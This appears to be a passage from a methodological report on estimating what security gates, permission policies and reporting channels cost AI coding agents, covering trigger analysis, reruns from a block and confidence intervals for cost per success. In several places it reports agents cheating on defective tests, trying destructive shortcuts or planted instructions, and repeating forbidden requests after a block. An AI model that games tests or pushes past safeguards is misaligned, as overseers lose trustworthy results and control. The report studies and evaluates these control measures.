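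runs per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the cost of a run has a standard deviation of $1, detecting the average difference of $0.10 takes about 1,570 runs per arm.

In the blocked runs, the cost difference is $0.50, so 63 blocked runs per arm are enough to detect it. At a block rate of 20%, an evaluator needs about 315 runs per arm to collect 63 blocked ones, a fifth of the number needed to detect the difference in average cost across all runs. The advantage of analyzing only blocked runs grows as blocks become rarer. At a block rate of 2%, the difference in average cost is one cent, and detecting it takes about 157,000 runs per arm, compared with about 3,150 when only the blocked runs are analyzed.

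These numbers depend heavily on the assumed standard deviation. If it were $0.50, they would all fall to a quarter of their size. Running the same tasks in both arms can also reduce them, if a task costs about the same each time it is run.

With only 100 runs per arm, as in the example, an evaluator would have about an 11% chance of finding a significant difference in average cost. If the observed difference were $0.10, its 95% interval would run from about −$0.18 to +$0.38. The evaluator could truthfully report "no significant difference", even though the data would be consistent with a 38% increase in average cost. If that whole increase fell on the 20% of runs that the gate blocked, each blocked run would cost almost $1.90 more.

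So a claim that a gate is free needs the upper end of the interval as well as the test result. Dividing that upper end by the block rate gives a rough idea of how expensive the blocked runs could be. (This assumes that inspection costs nothing and the other runs don't get cheaper.)

### Twelve coding agents under three security policies

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how security restrictions affected 12 coding agents. Each agent attempted all 89 tasks in the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times under each of three policies, for a total of 9,612 runs.

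Under the open policy, the agents had administrator rights, unrestricted internet access and a writable file system. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strict policy also limited internet access to a list of 205 domains and made the system files read-only. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, and they saw ordinary error messages when an action was blocked.

Davidovich and colleagues sorted the tasks without using the agents' results. They replayed the benchmark's own solution to each task under the strict policy. It still worked for 50 tasks. For another 32 it failed, but they wrote a different one that complied with the policy. The remaining seven tasks had no permitted solution, for example because the instructions required the agent to install a program in a read-only folder.

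| Tasks | Number | Cost under the middle policy, relative to open | Cost under the strict policy, relative to open | Success rate, open → strict | Strict runs with at least one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original solution still works | 50 | 1.18× | 1.14× | 73.8% → 71.8% | 14.4% |
| Needs a different solution | 32 | 1.75× | 2.59× | 70.3% → 54.5% | 51.6% |
| No permitted solution | 7 | | | | 67.8% |

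The 50 unaffected tasks and the 32 affected ones had similar success rates under the open policy, so the affected tasks don't seem to have been harder to begin with. Under the strict policy, the affected tasks cost 2.59 times as much on average, while the unaffected tasks cost 1.14 times as much. The affected tasks also accounted for 83.5% of the additional failures on tasks that were still solvable.

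The 2.59 is an average of ratios, one for each combination of agent and task, so a task whose cost rises from $0.05 to $0.15 counts as much as one whose cost rises from $5 to $15. The total cost of one attempt by each of the 12 agents at each of the 82 solvable tasks rose only 23%, from $918 under the open policy to $1,125 under the strict one. If every task had equal weight, the two ratios would imply an increase of about 71%.

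Part of this gap is probably because the largest relative increases were on tasks that had been cheap. Another part may be noise, since each ratio is based on three runs per policy and an unusually cheap set of open runs can inflate it a lot. The 23% figure is better for budgeting, but it doesn't show how much the cost of an individual task can change.

For individual agents, cost per task rises much less than cost per success, which is a second kind of dilution. The table covers all 89 tasks, and its last two columns are calculated from the others.

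| Agent | Cost of 89 tasks, open → strict | Change | Success rate, open → strict | Cost per success, open → strict | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $13.28 → $15.41 | +16% | 71.9% → 53.9% | $0.21 → $0.32 | +55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $113.89 → $138.21 | +21% | 73.4% → 55.1% | $1.74 → $2.82 | +62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $45.59 → $58.88 | +29% | 83.9% → 74.2% | $0.61 → $0.89 | +46% |
| Grok 4.5 | $46.20 → $123.49 | +167% | 82.0% → 74.9% | $0.63 → $1.85 | +193% |

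Luna's cost per task rose by 16%, the smallest increase among the 12 agents. But it also had one of the largest drops in success rate, so its cost per success rose by 55%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate and by far the largest increase in cost per task. Across the 12 agents, cost per success rose by between 38% and 193%.

The seven impossible tasks explain some of this. On the 82 solvable tasks, Luna's cost rose by 9% and its cost per success by 32%. These smaller figures are more relevant if the operator knows which tasks a policy rules out and can avoid giving them to the agent.

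Davidovich and colleagues also ran Luna 100 times under both the open and the strict policy on two of the affected tasks, building a compiler and training an image classifier. The strict policy roughly tripled the median cost of a run on each task. The success rate stayed at about 84% on the compiler task but fell from 90% to 29% on the classifier task. Almost all of the added cost came from the agent rebuilding missing tools by permitted means, and failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

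If mean costs rose as much as the medians did, cost per success roughly tripled on the compiler task and rose about ninefold on the classifier task. The same agent's average cost over the whole benchmark rose by only 16%.

A time limit probably kept the cost increases down. On the solvable tasks, the share of runs that timed out rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and some of those runs would have cost more with a later limit. Early stops, where the agent gave up, rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The study covers one benchmark and measures what the restrictions cost, but not what they prevent.

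### A reporting channel with no detectable average cost

Gomez's experiment with eight models and 1,800 runs has a detailed cost appendix. All nine programming problems had defective tests, so the interventions could have mattered in any run. That makes a flat average cost more informative here than in a workload where defects are rare.

| Condition | Runs that cheated | Mean cost per run | Change in mean cost | Adjusted change (95% interval) |
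|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 23.6% | $0.551 | | |
| Reporting channel | 15.0% | $0.547 | −1% | +4% (−5% to +13%) |
| Policy document | 9.7% | $0.579 | +5% | +14% (+5% to +24%) |
| Channel and policy | 5.3% | $0.528 | −4% | −4% (−12% to +4%) |
| Brief instruction | 16.9% | $0.813 | +48% | +11% (+2% to +21%) |

The adjusted figures come from a regression on the logarithm of each run's cost, which estimates the typical percentage change after allowing for differences between models and problems. The change in mean cost gives more weight to expensive models. Claude Fable 5 accounts for 46% of spending without an intervention, and its mean cost rose from $2.05 to $3.23 with the brief instruction. This increase is the main reason the instruction appears to add 48% to mean cost but 11% in the regression.

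Both methods are valid, but someone budgeting for the same mix of models would want the 48% figure. Even that may be too low, because it leaves out money spent on attempts that ended before the agent submitted anything.

Combining the channel and the policy reduced cheating the most and caused no detectable increase in average cost. The interval rules out a typical increase of more than about 4%. But if an average increase of about 4% fell entirely on the 26.4% of runs in which the agents filed a report, those runs would cost about 16% more.

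The policy alone made a typical run 14% more expensive. Gomez suggests that the policy led the agents to deliberate more, and that the channel gave them a way to resolve the conflict. The results for the brief instruction are consistent with this. Costs tended to rise most in the models whose cheating the instruction reduced least, though the comparison covered only eight models. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheating rose from 24.4% to 48.9% of runs and mean cost rose by 74%.

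Averaging over models also hides differences between them. With both interventions, GPT-5.3-Codex's mean cost rose by a third, from $0.129 to $0.172, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by a quarter, from $0.819 to $0.612. Each figure comes from 45 runs, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, but an operator who uses only one of these models should use that model's results, not the pooled ones.

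Gemini 3.1 Pro filed reports in 24 of its 45 runs. Gomez read the transcripts to check whether it was giving up. On the two problems she describes, the runs with reports were longer than typical runs without them, and on one problem they had 84 to 144 messages. Ten of the 24 also ended with a correct solution. The appendix doesn't give the cost of these runs separately. The agent may be more likely to file a report after struggling with a problem for a long time, so the length of these runs doesn't show that reporting is expensive.

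### Why comparing blocked and unblocked runs misleads

Comparing blocked with unblocked runs within one arm has the same problem, because blocks don't happen at random. Harder tasks give an agent more chances to try something forbidden, and they would also cost more and fail more often without a gate.

Suppose the 20 affected runs in the invented example would have cost $1.40 each without the gate because their tasks were harder. Blocked runs would still cost $1.50 and the others $1.00. Comparing the two groups within the gated arm would therefore put the added cost of a block at 50%, although the gate added only about 7% to the cost of the affected runs.

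Comparing blocked with unblocked runs can also understate a policy's effect, as the affected tasks in *Permission Denied* suggest. Under the strict policy, 66.2% of runs with no block passed, compared with 46.7% of runs with at least one block. If blocks occurred in about half of the runs and caused this entire gap, the policy would have lowered the success rate by about ten points. Comparing the arms directly gives a fall of 15.8 points.

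The two calculations use slightly different sets of runs, so their results may not match exactly. But Davidovich and colleagues point out that an agent may anticipate a restriction and never attempt the forbidden operation. The log then shows no block, even if the agent takes a longer route or fails as a result. A comparison within the arm would wrongly count such a run as unaffected.

### Logging what the gate would have done

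A fair comparison matches the blocked runs with runs from the arm without the gate that would have been blocked. The most direct way to find those runs is to run the gate in both arms but enforce its decisions in only one. In the other arm, the software records the first action the gate would have blocked and lets it proceed.

Companies that run online experiments call this approach trigger analysis. If a shop changes its checkout page, visitors who never reach the checkout see no difference and only add noise, so the analyst compares only the visitors who reached it in each arm. Multiplying the difference by their share of all visitors gives the effect on the whole site, just as multiplying by the block rate gives a gate's effect across all runs.

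The comparison works because the two arms are the same until the first block. The share of runs with a block, real or recorded, should therefore be about the same in both arms, and runs without one should cost the same, apart from inspection. If either is not true, the gate may be affecting the agent in some other way, or the logging may be faulty.

Only the first block in a run counts for this purpose, since the agent's later actions depend on whether the gate refused it. The evaluator also has to exclude the cost of the silent checks from the no-gate arm. Because that arm carries out forbidden actions, it usually has to run on a test system.

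A mistake in the set-up can make the comparison impossible. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) studied how a one-page rules file affects coding agents. Three agents worked on tasks that tempted them to cross a boundary, for example by using a destructive shortcut or following a planted instruction. For three of the four kinds of boundary, a gate stood between the agent and a simulated service. Dhuri planned to run the arms with and without the rules file in two conditions, gated and ungated, but because of an error in his script, they ran only in the gated one.

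The agents tried to cross a boundary in five of the 90 gated runs, and the gate blocked every attempt. No ungated run had the same instructions, so we can't tell what those five would have cost or done without the gate. A third arm ran without the gate and had a neutral file of about the same length. The same kinds of request reached the service in seven of its 45 runs. But its file also differed from those in the other arms, so it can't replace ungated runs with the same instructions.

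The study also shows why only the first block is comparable. After the gate refused its first forbidden request, one agent made six more, which it might not have made if the gate had let the first one through. Even with the right arms, the low rate of attempts would be a problem. If five of every 90 runs are blocked, collecting 63 blocked runs takes more than 1,100 runs per arm.

### Sorting tasks in advance

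Trigger analysis doesn't work for a written rule or a gate announced in the prompt, because the agent reads about it at the start and it can affect every run. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that when the prompt mentioned the gate, agents abandoned more runs than predicted from logs of runs where the gate was unannounced.

An evaluator can instead sort the tasks before the experiment by whether the intervention is likely to matter, as Davidovich and colleagues did with the benchmark's solutions. The evaluator has to sort them using information that doesn't depend on the experimental arm. Choosing tasks because their gated runs were expensive would bias the comparison toward finding that gating raises costs.

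Sorting tasks by whether the intervention should affect them is less precise than logging which runs were blocked. In *Permission Denied*, about half of the strict runs on tasks expected to be affected had no block, and about one in seven strict runs on the other tasks had one. Each group's average cost therefore still mixes blocked and unblocked runs. Sorting also requires a known solution or some other way to predict which tasks the intervention will affect.

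Dhuri's rules file shows how hard that prediction can be. With Claude Code, the file added three cents, or about 4%, to the $0.775 cost of a sequence of three tasks. A neutral file of similar length cost about the same, so the increase seems to come from reading any such file rather than from these particular rules.

But OpenAI's Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file and only 67.7% with it. One rule required certain requests to carry a key that prevents duplicates, and Codex added this requirement where the tasks hadn't asked for it. The other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The average for all four fell from 98.2% to 90.9%, a much smaller drop than Codex's but a larger change than any of the others'. Codex's pass rate fell in only six of 12 projects, and five of those weren't about payments, where the rule seemed most relevant.

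### Rerunning from the block

A third method starts from the logs of an agent that already runs without the proposed gate. Zhao and colleagues pass each recorded run through the new gate's rule and find the first point at which it would act. What they do next depends on the result:

- If the gate never acts, the recorded run already shows what would have happened, including its cost.
- If the gate ends the run, its cost is the spending up to that point. The operator decides in advance how to value the unfinished task.
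- If the gate refuses the action and lets the agent try again, the log can't show what follows. The evaluator restores a saved copy of the machine from just before the block and lets the agent continue from there.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on 7,200 recorded runs of an agent working in a sandboxed command line. They considered two gates that let the agent try again. One would have acted in 14% of the runs and the other in 41%. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent carried out a forbidden action.

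| Gate | Possible range from the log alone | Estimate after rerunning blocked runs | Result with the gate actually in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts in 14% of runs | 24.4% to 34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% |
| Acts in 41% of runs | 10.0% to 45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The log alone was not enough to determine whether either gate met a harm limit of 25%. Rerunning the blocked runs gave the same decisions as testing the gates live, with 15% as many calls to the agent. A smaller live test, designed to reach the same decisions, would have needed about twice as many calls as the reruns. These comparisons don't count the calls used to produce the original log, which is reasonable for an operator who already has one.

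An agent can continue after a gate blocks it. Assuming that a run ends at the first block would have underestimated harm by 4.3 and 6.5 percentage points for these gates. In a cost comparison, the same assumption would leave out everything the agent spends after that block.

The experiments measured harm and task success rather than dollars, but the method also allows tokens and calls as outcomes. For the invented gate, 315 logged runs would contain about 63 that the gate would have blocked. An evaluator could rerun those 63 from the block onward instead of starting 315 new runs. Both versions of a run would be identical up to the block, so earlier differences couldn't add noise to the comparison.

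This requires a log of spending at each step, because a total for the whole run doesn't show how much the agent had spent before the block. Zhao and colleagues found an equivalent problem with harm. For a gate that ends the run, detailed records let them certify that harm would be at most 6.4%. When the log showed only whether harm occurred, not at which step, the limit rose to 15.9%, because the harm might have come before the stop.

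Storage limits can remove the most important records. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich and colleagues left about a third of the transcripts out of their block counts because those transcripts were too long to store in full. Grok 4.5, the agent with the largest cost increase, had complete records for only 213 of 801 runs. Storing costs and gate decisions separately from the transcript would avoid this, since they take very little space.

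An operator may be unwilling to run an agent without a gate just to obtain a log. In that case, Zhao and colleagues recommend collecting the log with the most permissive gate that is safe. An evaluator can replay a stricter gate from that log, but not a looser one, because a looser gate would allow actions whose consequences are not in the log.

The accuracy of a rerun depends on how completely the original state is restored. Zhao and colleagues checked that the files matched, but a saved copy of a machine doesn't include a customer's mood or the current state of an external website. In all four of their live comparisons, harm was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than predicted from the reruns. The method also helps much less when the model changes. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so an evaluator would have had to restart every task from the beginning.

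## Estimating cost per success from a limited number of runs

Even when an evaluator compares the right runs, chance can change the cost per success a lot. Suppose an agent succeeds in two of 100 runs that cost $4 each. Its cost per success is $400 ÷ 2 = $200. With one success it would have been $400, and with three, about $133.

A 95% interval shows how uncertain the $200 estimate is. For two successes in 100 runs, the exact binomial interval for the success rate is 0.24% to 7.0%. Dividing the $4 cost per run by each end gives a cost per success between $57 and about $1,650. The upper end is much further from $200 than the lower end because, when the success rate is already close to zero, a small fall in it greatly raises the cost per success.

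This interval ignores variation in the cost of a run, which matters little here. If run costs had a standard deviation of $4, the average over 100 runs would have a standard error of 10%, while the standard error of the success rate is 70% of the rate itself. This relative error is roughly √((1 − *p*) ÷ number of successes), where *p* is the success rate, so precision depends mainly on the number of successes. Estimating the cost per success to within about 20% takes nearly 100 successes. At a success rate of 2%, that means about 4,700 runs and $19,000. If only blocked runs matter, the evaluator needs that many blocked runs, and the total is larger.

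Readers need the number of runs, as well as the success rate, to judge how reliable a cost per success is. Irregular reports a success rate of 4.16% and a cost of $965 per success for its network challenge, but not the number of runs. That rate would fit one success in 24 runs, which gives an interval of $190 to about $38,000 for the cost per success. It would also fit four successes in 96 runs, which gives an interval of $390 to $3,500.

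### When no run succeeds

If the true success rate is 2%, about 13% of experiments with 100 runs will have no successes. Erol and colleagues treat the cost per success as infinite in that case, while *One Success Isn't Reliability* leaves it undefined. "Undefined" is the better description, since failing every run doesn't prove that success is impossible.

If no run succeeds, the evaluator can still calculate a lower bound on the cost per success. If the success rate were above about 3/*n*, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no success in *n* runs. For 100 runs that limit is 3%, so at $4 per run, the lower bound is about $133 per success. In general, the bound is about a third of the money spent on the runs.

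Irregular recommends stating how much an evaluator spent on an unsolved task, and contrasts a task still unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. By the rule of three, the lower bound on cost per success is about $3,300 for the first task and 67 cents for the second. Both bounds assume independent runs with the same set-up.

Cost per success is undefined when no run succeeds. Reporting the average cost per task and the number of tasks solved avoids this problem, because both can still be calculated. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for software that keeps a language model working on a mathematical proof until a checker accepts it or the money runs out. The average includes the problems the model failed to solve.

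### Total cost over total successes, or an average over tasks

Suppose an agent attempts two tasks at $1 per run and succeeds on 90% of runs of one and 10% of runs of the other. Ten runs of each task cost $20 in total and produce ten successes on average, or $2.00 per success. But the cost per success is $1.11 on the easy task and $10.00 on the hard one, which average to $5.56.

The $2.00 figure is the cost per success if the operator runs both tasks equally often and accepts whatever succeeds. Nine out of ten successes then come from the easy task. If every task has to be completed, the cost per success rises to $5.56, because completing each of the two tasks once costs $11.11 on average. An operator who made ten runs of the easy task and 90 of the hard one would expect nine successes from each, and would also pay $100 ÷ 18 = $5.56 per success.

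The choice of method can change which agent looks cheaper. Suppose a second agent costs $1.20 per run and succeeds half the time on both tasks. Its cost per success is $2.40 by either method. That is more than the first agent's cost per success if the operator divides total cost by total successes, but less than half of it if every task must be done.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* divides total cost by total successes, while Erol and colleagues calculate the cost per success for each task and then average the results. Averaging needs many more runs, because a single task without a success makes the average infinite. With ten runs, a task with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of producing no success. Substituting the price of a human expert, as Erol and colleagues do, keeps the average finite.

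### Resampling the tasks

Health economists have worked with similar ratios for decades, because clinical trials record each patient's costs and outcome. One of their methods is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data at random to estimate how much the ratio varies.

Bachmann, Fairall and colleagues (2007), in *Methods for analyzing cost effectiveness data from cluster randomized trials*, applied the bootstrap to a trial of an educational programme in 40 South African clinics. The programme raised the share of patients who received appropriate care from 11% to 21% and the average cost per patient from 205 to 220 rand, so each additional patient treated appropriately cost 150 rand. Because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, Bachmann and colleagues resampled clinics first and then patients within them.

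In a test of an agent, tasks take the place of clinics and runs take the place of patients:

1. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test. Some tasks will appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, draw as many of its runs as the test contained, again with replacement. Keep each run's cost together with its outcome.
3. Divide the total cost of the drawn runs by their number of successes.
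4. Repeat this several thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results form the 95% interval.

Drawing individual runs without regard to tasks would make the interval too narrow. In the South African trial, only about 6% of the variation in outcomes was between clinics, whereas for the two tasks with success rates of 90% and 10%, 64% of the variation is between tasks. In a larger test with ten runs of each such task, the interval for the success rate would be about 2.6 times as wide as if the runs were independent. Adding tasks usually improves the estimate more than running the same tasks more times.

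Resampling the tasks assumes that they are a sample from a larger workload. An operator who will give the agent only these tasks can keep all of them and resample only the runs. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, uses a simpler version for success rates, averaging the repeats of each task and then resampling only the tasks.

The bootstrap fails when successes are rare. If two of 100 tasks succeed, with one run each, about 13% of the resamples contain no success. Their cost per success has to count as infinite, so the interval has no upper limit. Discarding them gives an upper limit that looks precise but is far too low. If no task succeeds, the cost per success is undefined in every resample and the method is useless.

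Infinite values are also the reason for using percentiles. *Protocol for the PINCER trial*, the plan for a trial of a pharmacist-led programme to reduce clinical errors, notes that a ratio of this kind may not have a finite mean or variance. It concludes that confidence intervals are impossible and plans at least 1,000 resamples instead. However, Fieller's theorem can give a confidence interval even if the ratio has no finite mean.

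Having few tasks causes a different problem. With four tasks, a bootstrap can draw only 35 different combinations, so the percentiles jump between a few values. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes software for large-scale evaluation, warns that percentile intervals can also be biased when the sample is small or the results are skewed. The software offers a bootstrap that corrects for bias and skewness. Bachmann and colleagues used the same correction, but it can't make up for a lack of successes.

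### Fieller's theorem

Fieller's theorem gives a formula for the confidence interval for a ratio. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses it for the extra cost of a treatment per extra year of life, and it works the same way for cost per success.

Let *c* be the average cost per run, *p* the success rate and *R* a possible value of the true cost per success. If *R* is correct, *c* − *Rp* should be close to zero. The method keeps every value of *R* for which the difference is small enough to be chance:

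(*c* − *Rp*)² ≤ 1.96² × (Var(*c*) − 2*R* × Cov(*c*, *p*) + *R*² × Var(*p*))

The variances measure the uncertainty in the two averages, and the covariance measures how the averages vary together. If failed runs cost more than successful ones, the covariance is negative, which widens the interval. When an agent attempts the same task several times, the variances and covariance have to account for the similarity between those runs.

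Solving the inequality for *R* gives the limits. If the success rate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, the interval has two finite ends. Otherwise, as Liu and Chen explain, the solution can be everything outside a finite range. For two successes in 100 runs at $4 each, it consists of all values above $84 and all values below −$537. Cost per success can't be negative, so the interval is $84 and above.

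*A review of instrumental variable estimators for Mendelian randomization* covers the same theorem for genetic studies and lists a third form, in which every number is possible. This can happen with a ratio of two differences, such as extra cost per extra success, when neither difference is clearly above or below zero. It shouldn't happen with cost per success, because the average cost of a run is normally well above zero.

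The table compares four interval methods for 100 different tasks, each run once at exactly $4. The Wilson interval is an alternative to the exact binomial interval, and *Spark-LLM-Eval* uses it because it works better than the usual formula for rates near 0 or 1.

| Successes in 100 runs | Cost per success | Exact binomial | Wilson | Bootstrap | Fieller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200 | $57 to $1,650 | $57 to $727 | at least $80 | at least $84 |
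| 4 | $100 | $40 to $364 | $41 to $255 | $50 to $400 | $51 to $2,510 |
| 20 | $20 | $14 to $32 | $14 to $30 | $14 to $33 | $14 to $33 |

The choice of method hardly matters with 20 successes, but with four, the upper limit ranges from $255 to $2,510 depending on the method. Fieller's method does worst with four successes because it assumes that the estimated success rate follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for so few. The exact and Wilson intervals are better for rare successes, provided the runs are independent. For more frequent successes and repeated tasks, the bootstrap is easier to get right.

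*Economic evaluation of the NET intervention versus guideline dissemination*, a study of head-injury care in emergency departments, calculated both Fieller and bootstrap intervals. Comparing the two is an easy check, and a large disagreement suggests that the data are too limited to rely on either interval.

### Pairing the arms by task

An evaluator can compare the two arms more precisely by giving both the same tasks. A task that is hard without the gate tends to be hard with it too, so the difference between the arms depends much less on which tasks were chosen. The bootstrap keeps this advantage if each draw takes a task's runs from both arms together. For each resample, the evaluator calculates cost per success in each arm and records the difference.

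In the invented example, the gate lowers cost per safe success from $2.08 to $2.04. If we treat the arms as two unrelated sets of 100 tasks, the approximate 95% interval for the difference is −$0.62 to +$0.53. Pairing the tasks narrows it to −$0.21 to +$0.12. Even the paired interval includes zero, so the example doesn't show that the gate saves money. Pairing would narrow the interval less with real data, because 80 tasks in the example have identical results in both arms, while a real agent's cost can vary greatly between two runs of the same task.

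*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) computes its intervals by resampling 10,000 times, in pairs where conditions share tasks and separately where they don't. The intervals are often wide. On airline tasks, GPT-5.4's score fell by 10 percentage points, but the interval runs from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 7. These intervals reflect uncertainty only in scores. An interval for a difference in cost per success would also have to account for uncertainty in costs.

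### What a cap does to the estimate

The full cost of a run that reaches its cap is unknown. Clinical trials have the same problem with patients who are still alive when the study ends. Liu and Chen describe two common mistakes: counting only the spending observed so far, which underestimates the full cost, and dropping the unfinished cases, which leaves mostly patients who died early, whose costs aren't typical.

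The usual methods for incomplete survival times don't solve this. A patient whose costs build up quickly will probably have high costs both when observation stops and at death, so the unobserved costs are related to the observed ones. The problem is worse for agents, because a spending cap stops the fastest spenders first.

Health economists often estimate cost over a fixed period, such as ten years. For an agent, the equivalent is the cost per success under a stated spending cap. An operator who will use the same cap can use the figure without adjustment, since the agent stops spending at that point. With a different cap, both the average cost and the success rate change.

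*h1* shows how large the change can be. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 100 research-level mathematical statements with known solutions. It proved 66 within $25 of spending per problem and 73 within $150. The software doesn't give up early, so each unsolved problem should have used its full budget.

| Cap per problem | Solved | Unsolved | Spent on unsolved problems | The same amount per solved problem |
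|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 66 | 34 | $850 | $13 |
| $150 | 73 | 27 | $4,050 | $55 |

Raising the cap produced seven more proofs and increased spending by between $3,375 and $4,250, or roughly $480 to $610 per additional proof. Someone who needs those particular proofs might be willing to pay that. But a rival system tested only with a $25 cap would look far cheaper per success, even if it were no better.

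Moalla and colleagues avoid this by plotting successes against average cost for a range of caps. They need only one set of runs, made under the highest cap, with a record of when each success occurred and how much the run had cost by then. An evaluator can use that record to calculate the result for any lower cap, as long as the agent doesn't change its behaviour according to how much money is left. Results for higher caps would require new runs.

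The number of attempts does not show how much work each one allowed, so a report also needs to state the cap. Moalla and colleagues point out that one attempt by the proof system Goedel-Architect allows up to 16 revisions of its plan, while one attempt by AxProverBase allows 50 rounds of work. Both papers report the result as a single attempt. A few long attempts may also be cheaper than many short ones. On five unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, letting *h1* continue could cost less than restarting it, though five problems are too few to support a general rule.

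### Different tasks in different arms

Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, studied ways to improve software tests. One model writes a set of tests. A tool then inserts small defects into the program, and a second model, the critic, writes more tests to catch the defects that the original set missed. Each defect caught counts as a kill, so cost is measured in dollars per kill.

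The first experiment compared three arms on five Python projects, three of them Otterson's own. One arm had no critic, one used Claude Sonnet 5 as the critic, and one used GPT-5.6 Terra.

| Arm | Projects with a result | Total cost | Kills | Cost per kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 5 | $0.48 | 254 | $0.0019 |
| Claude critic | 4 | $2.42 | 297 | $0.0081 |
| GPT critic | 5 | $1.33 | 556 | $0.0024 |

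On the four projects where both critics have valid results, the Claude critic cost about 2.5 times as much per kill as the GPT critic. The ratio rises to 3.4 when the largest project is included, but only the GPT critic has a valid result there. Its arm made 254 of its 556 kills on that project, for about 34 cents. Each arm also started from its own freshly written tests, whose quality varied a lot. Otterson drew no comparison from the table.

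A second experiment used like-for-like accounting instead. For each of four projects, the test-writing model produced five sets of tests. Otterson saved each set and had both critics continue from the same files. This mattered because, on one project, the five starting sets caught between 29 and 45 of 69 defects.

Starting from the same tests, the Claude critic made 457 additional kills for $11.14, or $0.0244 each. The GPT critic made 523 for $2.01, or $0.0038 each, so an additional kill cost 6.4 times as much with the Claude critic. These figures exclude kills by the original tests, so they aren't comparable with the first table. Token prices were similar, and most of the gap came from the Claude critic writing 6.7 times as much text. Ten of the Claude critic's rounds were rejected, compared with three of the GPT critic's.

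The ratio of 6.4 has no interval, and one based on four projects would be rough at best. Otterson warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable with so few groups. The interval for the difference in the share of remaining defects killed was 4 to 35 percentage points in a standard version and 2 to 37 in a stricter one. One of the 20 comparisons supplied 39 of the GPT critic's 66 extra kills.

A cap on reply length had distorted the first experiment even more seriously. The software limited Claude's replies to 16,000 tokens but did not limit GPT's. When it cut off a reply, it recorded the round as a failure with no kills. The original analysis found an advantage for the GPT critic with a *p*-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. After Otterson fixed the software and repeated the affected runs where possible, the *p*-value was 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

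Otterson also reports the money spent on discarded work. The runs that counted in the first experiment cost $4.23, but all recorded runs together cost $11.05. The smaller figure is right for comparing the critics, but the larger one is more useful for planning a similar study.

### What to report

To let readers check a cost per success and compare it with others, a report should give these details for each arm:

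- the number of tasks, runs and successes, and what counted as a success
- total spending, including failed runs, with discarded or repeated runs listed separately and any estimated costs marked, as in *Vero*
- the cap, and how many runs reached it
- a 95% interval, how the evaluator calculated it, and whether the arms shared the same tasks
- the amount spent on tasks that the agent never solved, and the number of runs it bought

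Assuming a $10 cap per run and 100 different tasks, the agent with two successes attempted each task once and spent $400 in total. No runs were discarded, and none reached the cap. The cost per success was $200, with an exact binomial interval of $57 to $1,650. The agent spent $392 of the total on the 98 tasks it did not solve.

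## Where the ratio ranks measures wrongly, and what to use instead

An evaluator with thousands of runs can estimate cost per success precisely and still choose the wrong safety measure, because the ratio doesn't show how many successes a measure adds. It also counts only the money or time a harmful run used, not the harm it did.

### Average cost and incremental cost

*RegHarness* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a checking layer for RATs, a team of language models that writes programs for a robot arm, here a simulated one. The layer makes RATs work one step at a time and keeps a step only if two further language-model roles, a verifier and an auditor, both approve the result. Otherwise the simulator goes back to the starting scene and RATs tries again. The layer is meant to make the robot more reliable rather than safer, but it affects costs in the same way as a gate.

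Liu and colleagues also had a coding agent revise the robot's library of skills after studying earlier failures. The study therefore has four arms of 180 runs each, on the same tasks. Costs are in Chinese yuan, at 6.67 to the dollar.

| Arm | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original skills, no checking layer | CNY 1.51 | 39.4% | CNY 3.83 |
| Original skills, checking layer | CNY 2.25 | 58.3% | CNY 3.85 |
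| Refined skills, no checking layer | CNY 1.04 | 75.0% | CNY 1.38 |
| Refined skills, checking layer | CNY 2.16 | 87.8% | CNY 2.46 |

With the original skills, the layer raised successes from 71 to 105, but cost per success hardly changed. A reader who looked only at the last column would conclude that the layer made no difference.

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio compares the arms directly. It divides the extra cost of one arm over another by the extra outcomes:

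incremental ratio = (cost₁ − cost₀) ÷ (outcomes₁ − outcomes₀)

With the original skills, the layer cost CNY 0.74 more per run and added 18.9 successes per 100 runs, or about CNY 3.90 per added success. That is almost the same as the existing average, so the average stayed about the same. An average rises when added successes cost more than existing ones and falls when they cost less, as in *FilingLoop*, where each additional requirement cost $0.62 and the average fell from about $1.61 to $1.48.

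With the refined skills, the layer raised the average cost per success from CNY 1.38 to CNY 2.46, and each success it added cost about CNY 8.80. The layer is worth using if a success is worth more than that CNY 8.80, even though it raises the average. It is therefore slightly better than doing without it if a success is worth CNY 10, but not if a success is worth CNY 5.

The ratio also depends on which arms are compared. Comparing the first arm directly with the last gives only CNY 1.34 per added success, because that figure averages the cheap gains from better skills with the expensive gains from the checks. An operator who can have the refined skills without the layer needs the CNY 8.80 figure.

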